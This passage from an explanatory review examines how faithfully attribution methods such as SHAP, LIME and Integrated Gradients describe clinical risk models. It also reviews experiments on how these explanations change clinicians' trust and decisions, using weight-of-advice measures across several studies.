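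| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat Integrated Gradients | Beat KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention did best except on the Transformer for length of stay, and it ran about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Fan and colleagues explain the exception by that model's poor training, as it was right 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet. For models without attention, they recommend Integrated Gradients even though it is slow. It beat LIME and the random ranking on all three of those models and did worse than GIM on only one.

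LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking in three of nine combinations, which is a good reason to test their output before showing it to doctors. But LIME used only 200 artificial patients per explanation, so its result may partly reflect the small sample. These counts also don't show how large the differences between methods were, and Fan and colleagues say that Integrated Gradients was close behind when it did not come first.

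The combined score mostly reflects comprehensiveness when the predicted risk is low. The surgical patient's risk can fall by at most 7.6 points, from 8.9% to 1.3%. The sufficiency factor therefore stays between 0.92 and 1, whichever features the method ranks highest.

### Records that no patient could have

The main objection to all these tests is that deletion creates unrealistic patients. Removing the top fifth of the entries from an intensive care record might leave a patient who is on a drug for low blood pressure but has no blood pressure recorded for hours. The training data had no such records, so if the model's output falls, it may be because the record is strange and not because important information was lost. The interventional rule has the same problem with correlated labs.

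Comparing with random deletions partly controls for the strange records that deletion creates, since random deletions create them too. But the top-ranked values are often extreme and closely linked to other values, so deleting them may produce stranger records than deleting at random.

A team at Seoul National University compared three ways to delete a value in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Each of them tests something slightly different:

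- **Removing the entry:** the model loses the lactate result and also the sign that somebody ordered a lactate.
- **Inserting the training median:** the model still sees that someone ordered the test, but a normal lactate may not fit the rest of the record.
- **Inserting the patient's own nearest value:** the software replaces the lactate with the closest earlier or later lactate from the same patient.

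The team used the last of these for its main results because it produces the most realistic records. But the method mainly tests how the model responds to recent changes. If the surgical patient's lactate was 1.6 in the evening and 3.4 at four in the morning, the replacement changes the record a great deal. If it was already 3.3 in the evening, the output will hardly change, even if the model relies heavily on her high lactate. The substituted value, though realistic by itself, may also not fit the rest of the record, as when an evening lactate is paired with a morning creatinine.

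Another remedy is to retrain the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain, which compares models trained with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. The retrained model has learned from the reduced records, so they are no longer unlike its training data. But retraining produces a different model. If a developer removes creatinine, the new model can get most of the same information from urea and lose little accuracy, even though the original relied on creatinine. A hospital that bought its model usually can't retrain it.

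In a related experiment, Du and colleagues trained a version of their transformer whose input included which lab tests a patient had, but not the results. Given one patient whose asthma got out of control and one whose asthma did not, the full model gave the first a higher risk 68.2% of the time, and the reduced model did so 67.6% of the time. For predicting a low sodium result, the figures were 86.7% and 69.8%. This is good evidence that lab values matter little for the asthma task and a lot for the sodium task, but it doesn't test whether the attributions for any one patient are right.

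### Faithfulness and clinical agreement measured separately

The Seoul team also measured plausibility, using SOFA, which grades how badly each organ system is failing, to derive which values in a record were clinically severe. The agreement score is the chance that a severe value gets a higher attribution than a non-severe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used the first 48 hours of 74,766 intensive care episodes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with five neural networks that predicted death, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week.

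The results for one of the networks, a pretrained transformer, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Method | AOPC | Agreement with SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE, the team's own method | 0.076 | 0.589 |
| TSR, a gradient method for time series | 0.054 | 0.573 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 |
| Dynamask, which learns a mask over the record | 0.032 | 0.503 |
| WinIT, which removes features over a time window | 0.030 | 0.611 |
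| Random ranking | 0.003 | 0.502 |

Dynamask and WinIT are about equally faithful by this test, but WinIT's attributions match SOFA better than any other method's, while Dynamask's match it no better than chance. Someone choosing a method by clinical agreement would pick WinIT, even though deleting its top-ranked values changes the prediction less than half as much as deleting TI-SAE's. WinIT's AOPC was less than half the highest on each of the five networks.

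TI-SAE had the highest AOPC on four of the networks, but the comparison somewhat favors it. The team trained its selector to choose patterns that would reproduce the model's output on their own and change it when removed, which is close to what the two measures test. This training objective can't fully explain the result, because applying it directly to the network's internal states gave a score of only 0.038. On the fifth network, TI-SAE scored 0.016 and Integrated Gradients 0.067.

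TI-SAE's agreement with SOFA reached 0.756 for one network that predicted death, but no method's average over the tasks and both databases exceeded 0.625 on any network. The attributions may be poor, or the models may use signals that SOFA doesn't include. The agreement score can't be used to tell which, and the team calls SOFA a coarse standard.

### Why known risk factors are not a test of faithfulness

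Many papers support their attributions by noting that the top features are established risk factors. This mainly tests whether the attributions are plausible, since a program that ignored the model and printed a textbook list of risk factors would pass. Attributions that correctly showed the model relying on the hour of a blood test would probably fail.

Du and colleagues' asthma study shows how easy the check is to pass. Their model's top features included severe asthma, frequent use of rescue inhalers and obesity, all of which fit the medical literature. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) also ranked high, which the researchers explained by the overlap between the two diseases. But the study's criteria excluded patients with evidence of COPD before the prediction date, so the ranking should have prompted questions about the data.

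The paper also reports that higher urea and a higher filtration rate were both associated with lower risk, and suggests that preserved kidney function reflects better general health. That explanation fits the filtration rate, but high urea usually suggests worse kidney function. Finding a physiological explanation is weak evidence that an attribution describes the model when one is available for almost any result. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is qualitative and that they did not formally test faithfulness or stability.

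Heart tracings give a clearer demonstration than tabular records because guidelines specify which part of the tracing a cardiologist should examine for each condition. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, compared attributions from 13 methods with these regions. For right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, Integrated Gradients placed 96% of its weight in the correct region. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, it placed 29% there, worse than the 38% for random attributions.

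The likely reason is that the method followed the height of the signal, with an average correlation of 0.69. In bundle branch block the diagnostic region contains the tallest waves, but in ischaemia it is nearly flat. Someone who tested only bundle branch block would have concluded that the method worked very well. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they assess plausibility, not faithfulness.

People's agreement with an attribution can be evidence that it is faithful to the model if they know how the model works. Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to divide the credit for a simple sickness score between two symptoms, and found that SHAP agreed with them much better than other methods. The score was higher when only one of the symptoms was present, which conflicts with medical intuition, so participants had to reason from the scoring rule. Clinicians looking at a deterioration alert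 know a great deal about patients but usually nothing about how the model calculates risk.

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) compared explanations of deterioration predictions with the causes recorded by the hospital's own system. Where the recorded cause was mainly a vital sign, 75% to 80% of the explanations matched it. This test is more demanding than comparing explanations with a general list of risk factors, because it checks each one against the cause recorded for that patient. But it tests the model and the explanation together, so if the model did not use the recorded cause, an explanation that correctly reflected this would count as a failure.

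### Models with known answers

Attributions can be checked against the true contributions when the model is simple enough to read. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) did this with a logistic regression that used words from clinical text. SHAP's list of top words matched the model's except for one missing word and one extra. LIME's list shared only two words with the model's, "intubated" and a shortened form of "unresponsive". This is strong evidence against that use of LIME, because LIME fits a straight line and a linear model should be its easiest case. SHAP's success is less informative, since a method can describe a weighted sum correctly and still do badly on a model made of a thousand decision trees.

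Researchers can also generate artificial patients whose outcomes follow a known rule, train a complex model on them, and compare the model's attributions with that rule. But the model may learn a different rule. For example, the outcome may depend only on creatinine, but urea may be so closely correlated with it that the model divides weight between the two. A faithful attribution would then give urea some credit, and researchers would count this as an error.

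Writing the model by hand avoids this problem, but someone must still decide which attribution is correct. For the model that uses only creatinine, the correct attribution to urea was 0 under the interventional rule and 0.8 under the conditional rule. A known-answer test is therefore fair only to methods designed to compute that answer.

### Randomising the model's weights

Another test replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, then calculates the attributions again. This erases what the network learned about disease, so the attributions should change. If the chart for the surgical patient still shows the same bars in the same order, they came from her record and not from what the model learned. A program that ranked lab results by how abnormal they were would fail this test, even though its explanations would look plausible on the ward.

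Boosted trees have no such weights, but a developer can get a similar effect by shuffling outcomes among the training patients and refitting the trees.

Results from this test need careful interpretation because Integrated Gradients will often give lactate the longest bar, even in a random network, if the patient's lactate is far from the baseline and everything else is close to it. That bar may still describe the random network faithfully, since such a network also responds most to the input that differs most from the baseline. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) cites earlier studies of this kind, which found that the structure of the input carries over into attribution maps.

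Passing a test of whether attributions change with the model's weights is only a minimum requirement. An attribution that passes depends on the model in some way, but it may still describe it badly.

### Stability under repetition and retraining

KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, so two runs for the same patient can differ. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how many of the top features keep a reliable order. They run a method 50 times on the same case, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and calculate how far neighbouring distributions overlap. Their distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, it is:

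d = [ 2Φ(z) − 1 ] / Φ(z), where z = Δ / (2σ)

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Suppose the surgical patient's bars vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. The distance is then 0.81 between lactate (0.9) and creatinine (0.6), and 0.66 between creatinine and respiratory rate (0.4). With a threshold of 0.8, a doctor could rely on lactate ranking above creatinine, but not on creatinine ranking above respiratory rate.

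On a diabetes dataset, SHAP gave nearly identical values in every run because the sample was large enough. On heart disease data with a random forest, SHAP's reliable order was at least as long as LIME's in 74% of cases, and LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's in 36%, with ties counted in both figures. Random attributions did at least as well as SHAP in 16% of cases. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes DLIME, a more stable variant of LIME.

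A more stable method is not necessarily more faithful. Software that always assigned the whole prediction to age would be perfectly stable, even if the model relied on other inputs. Hutchinson and colleagues found that two of their eight methods barely varied, whichever version of the heart tracing they used, because those methods are nearly deterministic by construction.

Stability across similar patients is harder to interpret, because the model may treat them differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees one SHAP value for age and assumes that patients of a similar age have similar values. Plotting the values for the 50 most similar patients can show that they don't. But even values that rise smoothly with age can misrepresent how the prediction changes when only age changes. In a model that adds up one curve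 per feature, however, SHAP values recover that change exactly.

Retraining the model is usually the hardest test for attributions. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined groups of models whose predictions are averaged to make them more stable. On data from the Framingham heart study, the two blood pressure readings were the most important features in one model of the group but ranked at the bottom in some others.

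Attributions that differ between retrained models aren't necessarily wrong, because the models may use different features. The neuroimaging review *Explainable AI* argues that explanations should differ when models reach the same decisions in different ways. A hospital can use retraining to learn whether a large attribution for blood pressure reflects the data or only the model it bought.

Researchers can check the stability of an explanation method separately by keeping the risk model fixed. When the Seoul team retrained only the part of TI-SAE that selects the important patterns, the two lists of 64 patterns had about 53 in common, or 71% of the distinct patterns across both lists.

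### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues introduced the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanations of the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs, but almost all thought the sizes of the attributions could not be compared between methods.

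The researchers turned these answers into six measures and applied them to six attribution methods. Their tabular data covered criminal defendants and loan applicants, not patients. For a neural network with seven features about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that one method's order tended to reverse the other's. Overlap among the top five features was higher, but this is weak evidence of agreement because two random lists of five from the same seven features would share at least 60% of their features, and 71% on average.

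Some attribution methods disagree because they measure different things. Integrated Gradients usually agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but not with the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a feature. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same reference, the same treatment of unknown features and the same kind of artificial patients. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, such as log-odds, and divide the record into the same features.

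Some clinical studies have found less disagreement between attribution methods. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* reports moderate agreement on average between pairs of methods over five independent runs. Even at that level of agreement, a hospital that swapped one method for another would change what clinicians see.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people with machine learning experience pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They would have done better to rerun the model with changed inputs, which tests each explanation directly.

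Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong, since methods that use the same unrealistic patients can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. Models trained this way may be easier to describe, but agreement between methods is then only weak evidence that the attributions are correct.

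### What a good score says about one patient

Benchmark scores are averages, so a drop of 5 points could come from 900 patients whose predicted risk fell by 6 points and 100 whose risk rose by 4. For those 100, the features shown in the chart as the main reasons for the high score were lowering it. Developers should publish the spread of the scores, both overall and for groups such as patients with few lab results.

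Scores also change with the patients. The Seoul team trained a transformer to predict death using MIMIC-III, then applied it to MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014, after removing overlap between the two. The model was as accurate as before, but the AOPC of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. A hospital can't assume that an explanation method still works on its own patients just because the model's predictions are still accurate.

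A good average across patients gives the doctor a reason to take the chart seriously, just as a laboratory's quality record gives her a reason to believe its results. To learn more about a particular patient, the software has to run the test on that patient's record. A model with 97 features has 147,440 possible groups of three. The software could pick a few thousand of these groups at random, replace the values in each, and check whether any replacement lowers the patient's predicted risk more than replacing the three features on the chart.

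If none does, the chart probably shows the inputs her score depends on most, given the chosen replacement values. The single replacement in the first table is easier to use at the bedside. If the doctor doubts the lactate sample, the drop from 8.9% to 3.8% is a good reason to repeat the test before acting on the score.

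## How explanations change clinicians' trust and decisions

Whether an attribution changes a doctor's mind may not depend on how accurately it describes the model. Researchers measure the effect of explanations by giving clinicians written cases with and without them, then recording how much the clinicians' judgements change or how much they say they trust the model. Most of these experiments do not separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so they measure how persuasive the explanations are, and a shift towards the model's prediction is not necessarily an improvement.

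### Weight of advice

Suppose the doctor on call puts the surgical patient's risk at 3%. The model's estimate is 9%, and after seeing it she settles on 6%. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from her first estimate to the model's that her final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (6 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the model's. If a bar chart beside the score had moved her estimate to 8%, the weight would have been 5/6, or 0.83, which is 0.33 higher than without the chart.

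The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the patient's true risk. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and the patient's lactate is normal, the model would put her risk at 3.8% with the correct result, close to the doctor's first estimate. Moving to 8% would then make the doctor's estimate worse, but the weight of advice would still be 0.83.

Most people give advice less weight than their own opinion. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reviews earlier experiments, few of which involved clinicians. Participants commonly gave advice from other people a weight of 0.2 to 0.3, and mostly gave advice from algorithms a weight of 0.15 to 0.45. A weight of 0.5, which means averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's, works best when both are equally good judges. A doctor should therefore give more weight than that to an accurate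 model and less to a poor one.

One proposed reason people give advice little weight is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If so, explaining the advice should increase its weight. The adviser's track record also matters. In a general-knowledge experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe, participants gave good advisers an average weight of 0.52 and poor ones 0.26.

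### Comparing the same advice with and without an explanation

An experiment can show what an explanation adds only if clinicians also judge cases with the same advice but no explanation. A well-known 2018 study lacks this comparison. In it, Lundberg and colleagues tested a system that predicts hypoxaemia (dangerously low blood oxygen) during surgery. Anaesthetists made better predictions with the system than without it, and the researchers estimated that anaesthetists could anticipate 30% of episodes with its help, instead of 15%. But the system showed the risk and the contributing factors together, so the whole gain might have come from the risk estimate.

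*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared three ways of displaying software's advice to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. One display gave only the result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added both the chart and a clinical interpretation. Participants made a decision about each case, saw the advice, and decided again. Each display came with six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the displays.

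Averaged over all participants, the weight of advice was about 0.5 for the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with SHAP and the interpretation. The increase varied with seniority and department:

| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (in specialist training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Fellows (in advanced training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
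| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |

Each p-value comes from a test of all three displays at once, so it doesn't show whether SHAP alone made a difference in that group. For residents, the chart added 0.08 and the interpretation added another 0.14. Faculty started with the lowest weight and changed the most, but there were only about 11 of them. In the surgical departments, the chart made almost no difference.

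The interpretation may have worked because it made the chart easier to understand, or because clinicians find a medical argument convincing with or without a chart. The study can't separate these possibilities because no display included the interpretation without SHAP.

Neither the abstract nor the subgroup tables give separate results for wrong advice, so the weights don't show whether clinicians who followed the recommendations more closely made better decisions. They did if all the recommendations were right, but if some were wrong, the interpretation may also have led clinicians to give unnecessary transfusions or withhold necessary ones.

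### Sepsis doses and survival estimates

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that explaining the software's recommendations had no added effect on the doses doctors chose. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors saw only the data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, a dose suggested by software, or the software's dose with the five features that mattered most.

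The researchers compared these doses with those of doctors who saw only the data for the same patients. The fluid dose differed by 90 ml an hour with the software's suggestion alone and by 85 ml an hour with the explanation added. The vasopressor dose differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. These figures count changes in either direction, so unlike weight of advice, they do not measure how far doctors moved towards the suggested dose. Doctors spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), which suggests that they did not study it closely.

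The list of features was also a weak explanation. The software sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The list showed the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average, which does little to explain why the group should get that dose. Several doctors said the features did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also had no agreed correct dose to check the software or the doctors against.

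Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 physicians in Vienna the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care, saw a computed estimate, and estimated again. The computed estimate for each patient was the same with or without an explanation, and physicians saw one version or the other at random. They believed the two versions came from different systems.

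The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115). The physicians left their estimate unchanged in 30% of cases. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, so they typically moved about halfway toward the advice. An average weight of about a third therefore doesn't mean that physicians typically moved a third of the way.

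Laxar and colleagues tested an even weaker explanation. Their published example mixes real and fictional factors, and its values are random. If the physicians saw charts like this throughout, the experiment shows that adding a chart did not in itself make them follow the advice, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a faithful attribution.

### Cancer risk in general practice

The QCancer studies used a better explanation. QCancer is a set of regression formulas that use symptoms and risk factors to estimate a patient's chance of having cancer. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (2022) tested how general practitioners (GPs) in England responded to QCancer's estimates. The GPs read about invented patients with possible bowel cancer, estimated the risk, saw QCancer's estimate, and could then revise their own.

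In an analysis of the same experiment, Pálfi and colleagues found that the GPs gave the algorithm and their own judgement equal weight on average, which is more weight than people gave to advice in most earlier experiments. Half of the GPs had first read about the algorithm's accuracy and that it came from a study of 2.5 million patients, but this made no difference to how much they revised their estimates. Clinicians using TREWS at Johns Hopkins came to trust it by seeing it perform, which may have more effect than reading about a model's accuracy.

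When the GPs changed their risk estimates, they did not often change their decisions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GPs' inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changed decisions fitted clinical guidelines better. The weight of advice on a risk estimate can therefore be high even when the treatment stays the same. If the doctor on call would review the surgical patient at either 6% or 8%, moving her estimate between those figures doesn't change the patient's care.

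A follow-up study with GPs added a bar chart showing each feature's relative weight in the prediction. Rago and colleagues report that the chart improved neither the GPs' trust in the advice nor their use of it. The bars came from the formula's own coefficients, so a poor approximation of the model is unlikely to explain this result. The researchers suspected that the GPs struggled to understand the chart.

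### A positive result for heart attack predictions

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that an explanation had an effect. They recruited healthcare workers online and analysed answers from 28 of them, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each participant estimated the chances of an imminent heart attack for two similar patients, before and after seeing the software's prediction for each. Only one of the two predictions came with an explanation.

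The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation. The software predicted only whether a heart attack would occur, and the researchers counted a yes as 100%. A nurse who first estimated the risk at 40% and gave a yes a weight of 0.31 would have raised the estimate to about 59%.

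The screen showed each diagnosis in the patient's history as a dot, which participants could read only by moving the cursor over it. The explanation coloured the dots that had influenced the prediction and summarised them in writing. It also showed conditions the patient did not have that would have changed the prediction. Participants may therefore have raised their estimates because the explanation directed them to evidence they had overlooked, rather than because it made the software more convincing. This would be useful, but a chart of lab results the doctor has already read might not have the same effect.

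Panigutti and colleagues chose patients for whom the software was right, so moving further towards its prediction was an improvement. Their experiment doesn't show whether the explanation would have been less persuasive if the software had been wrong. They also used absolute values in their formula for the weight given to advice, so a participant who moved away from the advice would still get a positive weight. A doctor whose estimate went from 3% to 2% after advice of 9% would get 0.17, whereas Laxar and colleagues would have recorded 0.

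### Why the results differ

| Study | Clinicians | Added explanation | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion study | 63 | SHAP chart | 0.5 (mean weight) | 0.6 |
| Panigutti and colleagues | 28 | Relevant past diagnoses | 0 (median weight) | 0.31 |
| Laxar and colleagues | 32 | Chart of influential factors | 0.35 (median weight) | 0.31 |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 | List of five features | 90 ml an hour | 85 ml an hour |

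Small samples don't explain the split very well. The size of the largest effect is very uncertain, because it comes from the smallest study, in which each person judged only one patient per display. But the Vienna experiment had over 1,800 usable judgements, and each physician saw both versions, so it would probably have detected an increase of 0.1, about what the SHAP chart added in the transfusion study. It found a slight decrease.

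Nagendran and colleagues suggest that there may have been a ceiling effect, with the suggested dose alone already moving doctors as far as they were willing to go. This is possible for the sepsis doses but a poor explanation for the Vienna result, where a weight of 0.35 left plenty of room. In the transfusion study, faculty had the most room to move and moved the most, but residents gained less from the chart than fellows did, despite starting lower.

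The task may matter more. In the experiments where explanations had no effect, the advice was a number on the same scale as the clinician's answer, either a dose or a percentage. Clinicians can move their answer partway toward such a number without knowing the reasons for it, as many of the physicians in Vienna seem to have done. Panigutti and colleagues' participants had to give a percentage but received only a yes, and one of them asked for a numerical estimate. The explanation may have helped them decide how far to change their estimate. This fits the results, but no experiment has tested it by giving the same advice both as a number and as a yes.

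The quality of the explanations also differed. The lists and charts for sepsis and survival gave doctors little information about the patient, while the transfusion study and the study by Panigutti and colleagues used explanations of actual predictions. But quality can't fully account for the different results, because GPs did not respond to a chart taken directly from QCancer's formula.

### Format and content

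To find out why the GPs had not responded, Rago and colleagues compared ways of explaining QCancer to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant saw a SHAP chart for some patients and occlusion results for others. Half saw the occlusion results as a chart and half as text. Those given text read, for example, that difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.793%, relative to no difficulty swallowing.

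That figure comes from an example patient, a 65-year-old woman with an estimated 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Resetting her difficulty swallowing to "no" would reduce the risk to about 1%. Her age of 65, compared with a baseline of 40, is assigned another 28.7 percentage points. The attributions for the six listed features add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because occlusion counts interactions between features repeatedly. SHAP avoids this, but its values can't be described as simply in words, so the researchers did not include a text version.

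Both groups said they understood occlusion better than SHAP overall, but the difference depended on the format. The public rated the occlusion and SHAP charts almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.6 out of 10, but rated the occlusion text higher, at 6.6, so their preference came from the text rather than the simpler calculation. Students rated both occlusion formats somewhat above the SHAP chart, but only the text's advantage was statistically significant.

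The results for trust were different. The public trusted the occlusion text more than the SHAP chart, while students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart and showed no clear preference for the text. With 69 students in two groups, some of this inconsistency may be due to chance. The experiment also had no text version of SHAP, so it can't show whether students would still prefer occlusion if both methods used text.

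Participants overestimated how well they understood the explanations. The researchers asked them to choose the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options. Students chose correctly about 24% of the time for SHAP, no better than guessing, and about 39% of the time for occlusion. Yet they had rated their understanding of SHAP at 6.2 out of 10. Most could identify the most important feature, even though many did not know what the length of a bar meant.

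A doctor who accepts the wrong description of the percentage as the part of the predicted risk associated with the feature could treat an abnormal value just to remove its share of the risk. The descriptions may have been hard to tell apart, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge, and experienced doctors might do better than students. But few doctors on a ward will have the definition in front of them.

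Clinicians also prefer simple formats. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of healthcare professionals' views, reports that they like bar charts, grouped features and whole-number percentages, and are confused by decimals, negative values and figures that don't add up to 100%. A standard SHAP chart contains the first two, and the occlusion values for the example patient would have all three problems. A hospital could round the figures and replace minus signs with the words "lowers risk" without changing the calculation.

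### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians' reports of their own trust can be misleading, although they are much easier to collect than measurements of their decisions. After the sepsis experiment, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and consultants rated it at 2.0. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and how closely doctors followed the explained suggestions, and question whether self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

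The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a doctor who truthfully called the explanation useless could still follow the recommended dose because she trusted the software. A better test would compare each doctor's rating with how much the explanation changed her doses, but each doctor saw only about three patients per condition, too few to measure that change reliably.

In Vienna, what physicians reported differed more clearly from what they did. Months after the experiment, they recalled a median trust of 7 out of 10 in the system with explanations and 4 in the one without (p = 0.007), although they had given the advice no more weight when it was explained. Judging by a survey alone, the explanations would have seemed to work. In Panigutti and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants moved further towards the explained prediction, but their stated trust in the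 two systems did not differ (p = 0.881).

Clinicians may know roughly how much they follow a system without knowing what the explanation contributed. Laxar and colleagues also asked physicians how much the software as a whole had influenced them, and the answers correlated strongly with each physician's median weight of advice (r = 0.81). In the transfusion study, acceptance of the advice also correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability ratings. The physicians in Vienna were wrong about where the advice came from. They rated the influence of medical scores at 3.8 out of 10 and that of the computer model at 5.7, although the model's estimates were based on a medical score.

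In a survey by Brown and colleagues, nurses and physicians said that attributions had increased their trust in a deterioration model's predictions. But they did not rate their trust in a prediction before seeing its explanation, so they had to judge afterward how much they would have trusted it without one. All the cases also looked high-risk, so respondents who already agreed with the model had little reason to say that the explanation had reduced their trust.

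Besides collecting self-reports, the survey asked participants to rank the five features that they thought best showed the patient was at risk. They did this before seeing any explanation and could change the ranking after each one. They changed 0.81 rankings on average after seeing an attribution, more than after the other kinds of explanation. Attributions can therefore change which results a clinician considers important.

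However, this number is hard to interpret. The patient table contained only 13 of the model's 55 features, all chosen because at least one explanation in the study used them. This made it easier for participants to pick the same features as the model from the start, which left less to change. Each new ranking also began with the participant's previous choices filled in, which made it easy to keep them. The participants did not estimate the patient's risk or decide on treatment, so a changed ranking may have had no consequences for the patient.

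### Approval of familiar reasons

Clinicians who praise an attribution often mean that it matches what they expected. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, who strongly supported SHAP as a way to understand a model's prediction. Many said that it agreed with their clinical experience. One had expected the most important feature to be NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was, though most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation.

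Smaller evaluations show the same pattern. In a study of diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery, Algeffari and colleagues asked five clinicians to rate the study's SHAP explanations on seven statements. Average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5, and agreement with clinical experience was among the highest-scoring statements. A panel like this mainly judges whether explanations are plausible, and the researchers say the ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

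The comments about implausible features in the sepsis experiment suggest that clinicians also react badly to unfamiliar reasons. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma for developers, because a model may be valuable for using patterns that doctors don't notice, but an explanation based on those patterns is unlikely to persuade them. A developer who chose explanations based on clinicians' approval would tend to remove the unfamiliar reasons, even where the model relied on them.

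A doctor on call will find a high lactate a convincing reason for a high-risk prediction even if, unknown to her, the sample came from another patient. Her agreement with the explanation is therefore poor evidence that the prediction is right. Only experiments that include wrong predictions can show whether clinicians recognize this.

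## When the prediction is wrong

An attribution depends on the model, the patient's inputs and the reference, but not on what later happens to the patient. Suppose a hundred patients have exactly the same recorded values as the surgical patient. The model puts each of them at 9%, and if that figure is accurate, about nine will die or go to intensive care within a day and 91 will not. All hundred get the same chart, so the doctor can't use it to pick out the nine. In symbols:

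P(outcome | inputs, attribution) = P(outcome | inputs)

The left side is the probability of an outcome given the inputs and the attribution chart, and the right side is the probability given the inputs alone. Methods that draw random samples, such as KernelSHAP, may produce slightly different bars for two of these patients, but the difference is unrelated to which of them is in danger.

Nobody on a ward can keep 97 inputs in mind, so a chart that picks out the important ones could help even though it adds no information. Some patterns of bars may also go with more frequent errors. For example, scores that depend mostly on a lactate nobody measured may be wrong more often. But a doctor could learn this only from records of many past predictions and their outcomes, and it still wouldn't help her distinguish two patients with identical inputs. For that she needs information the model didn't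 receive, such as how each patient looks or what happened to the blood sample on its way to the laboratory.

### A spoiled potassium sample

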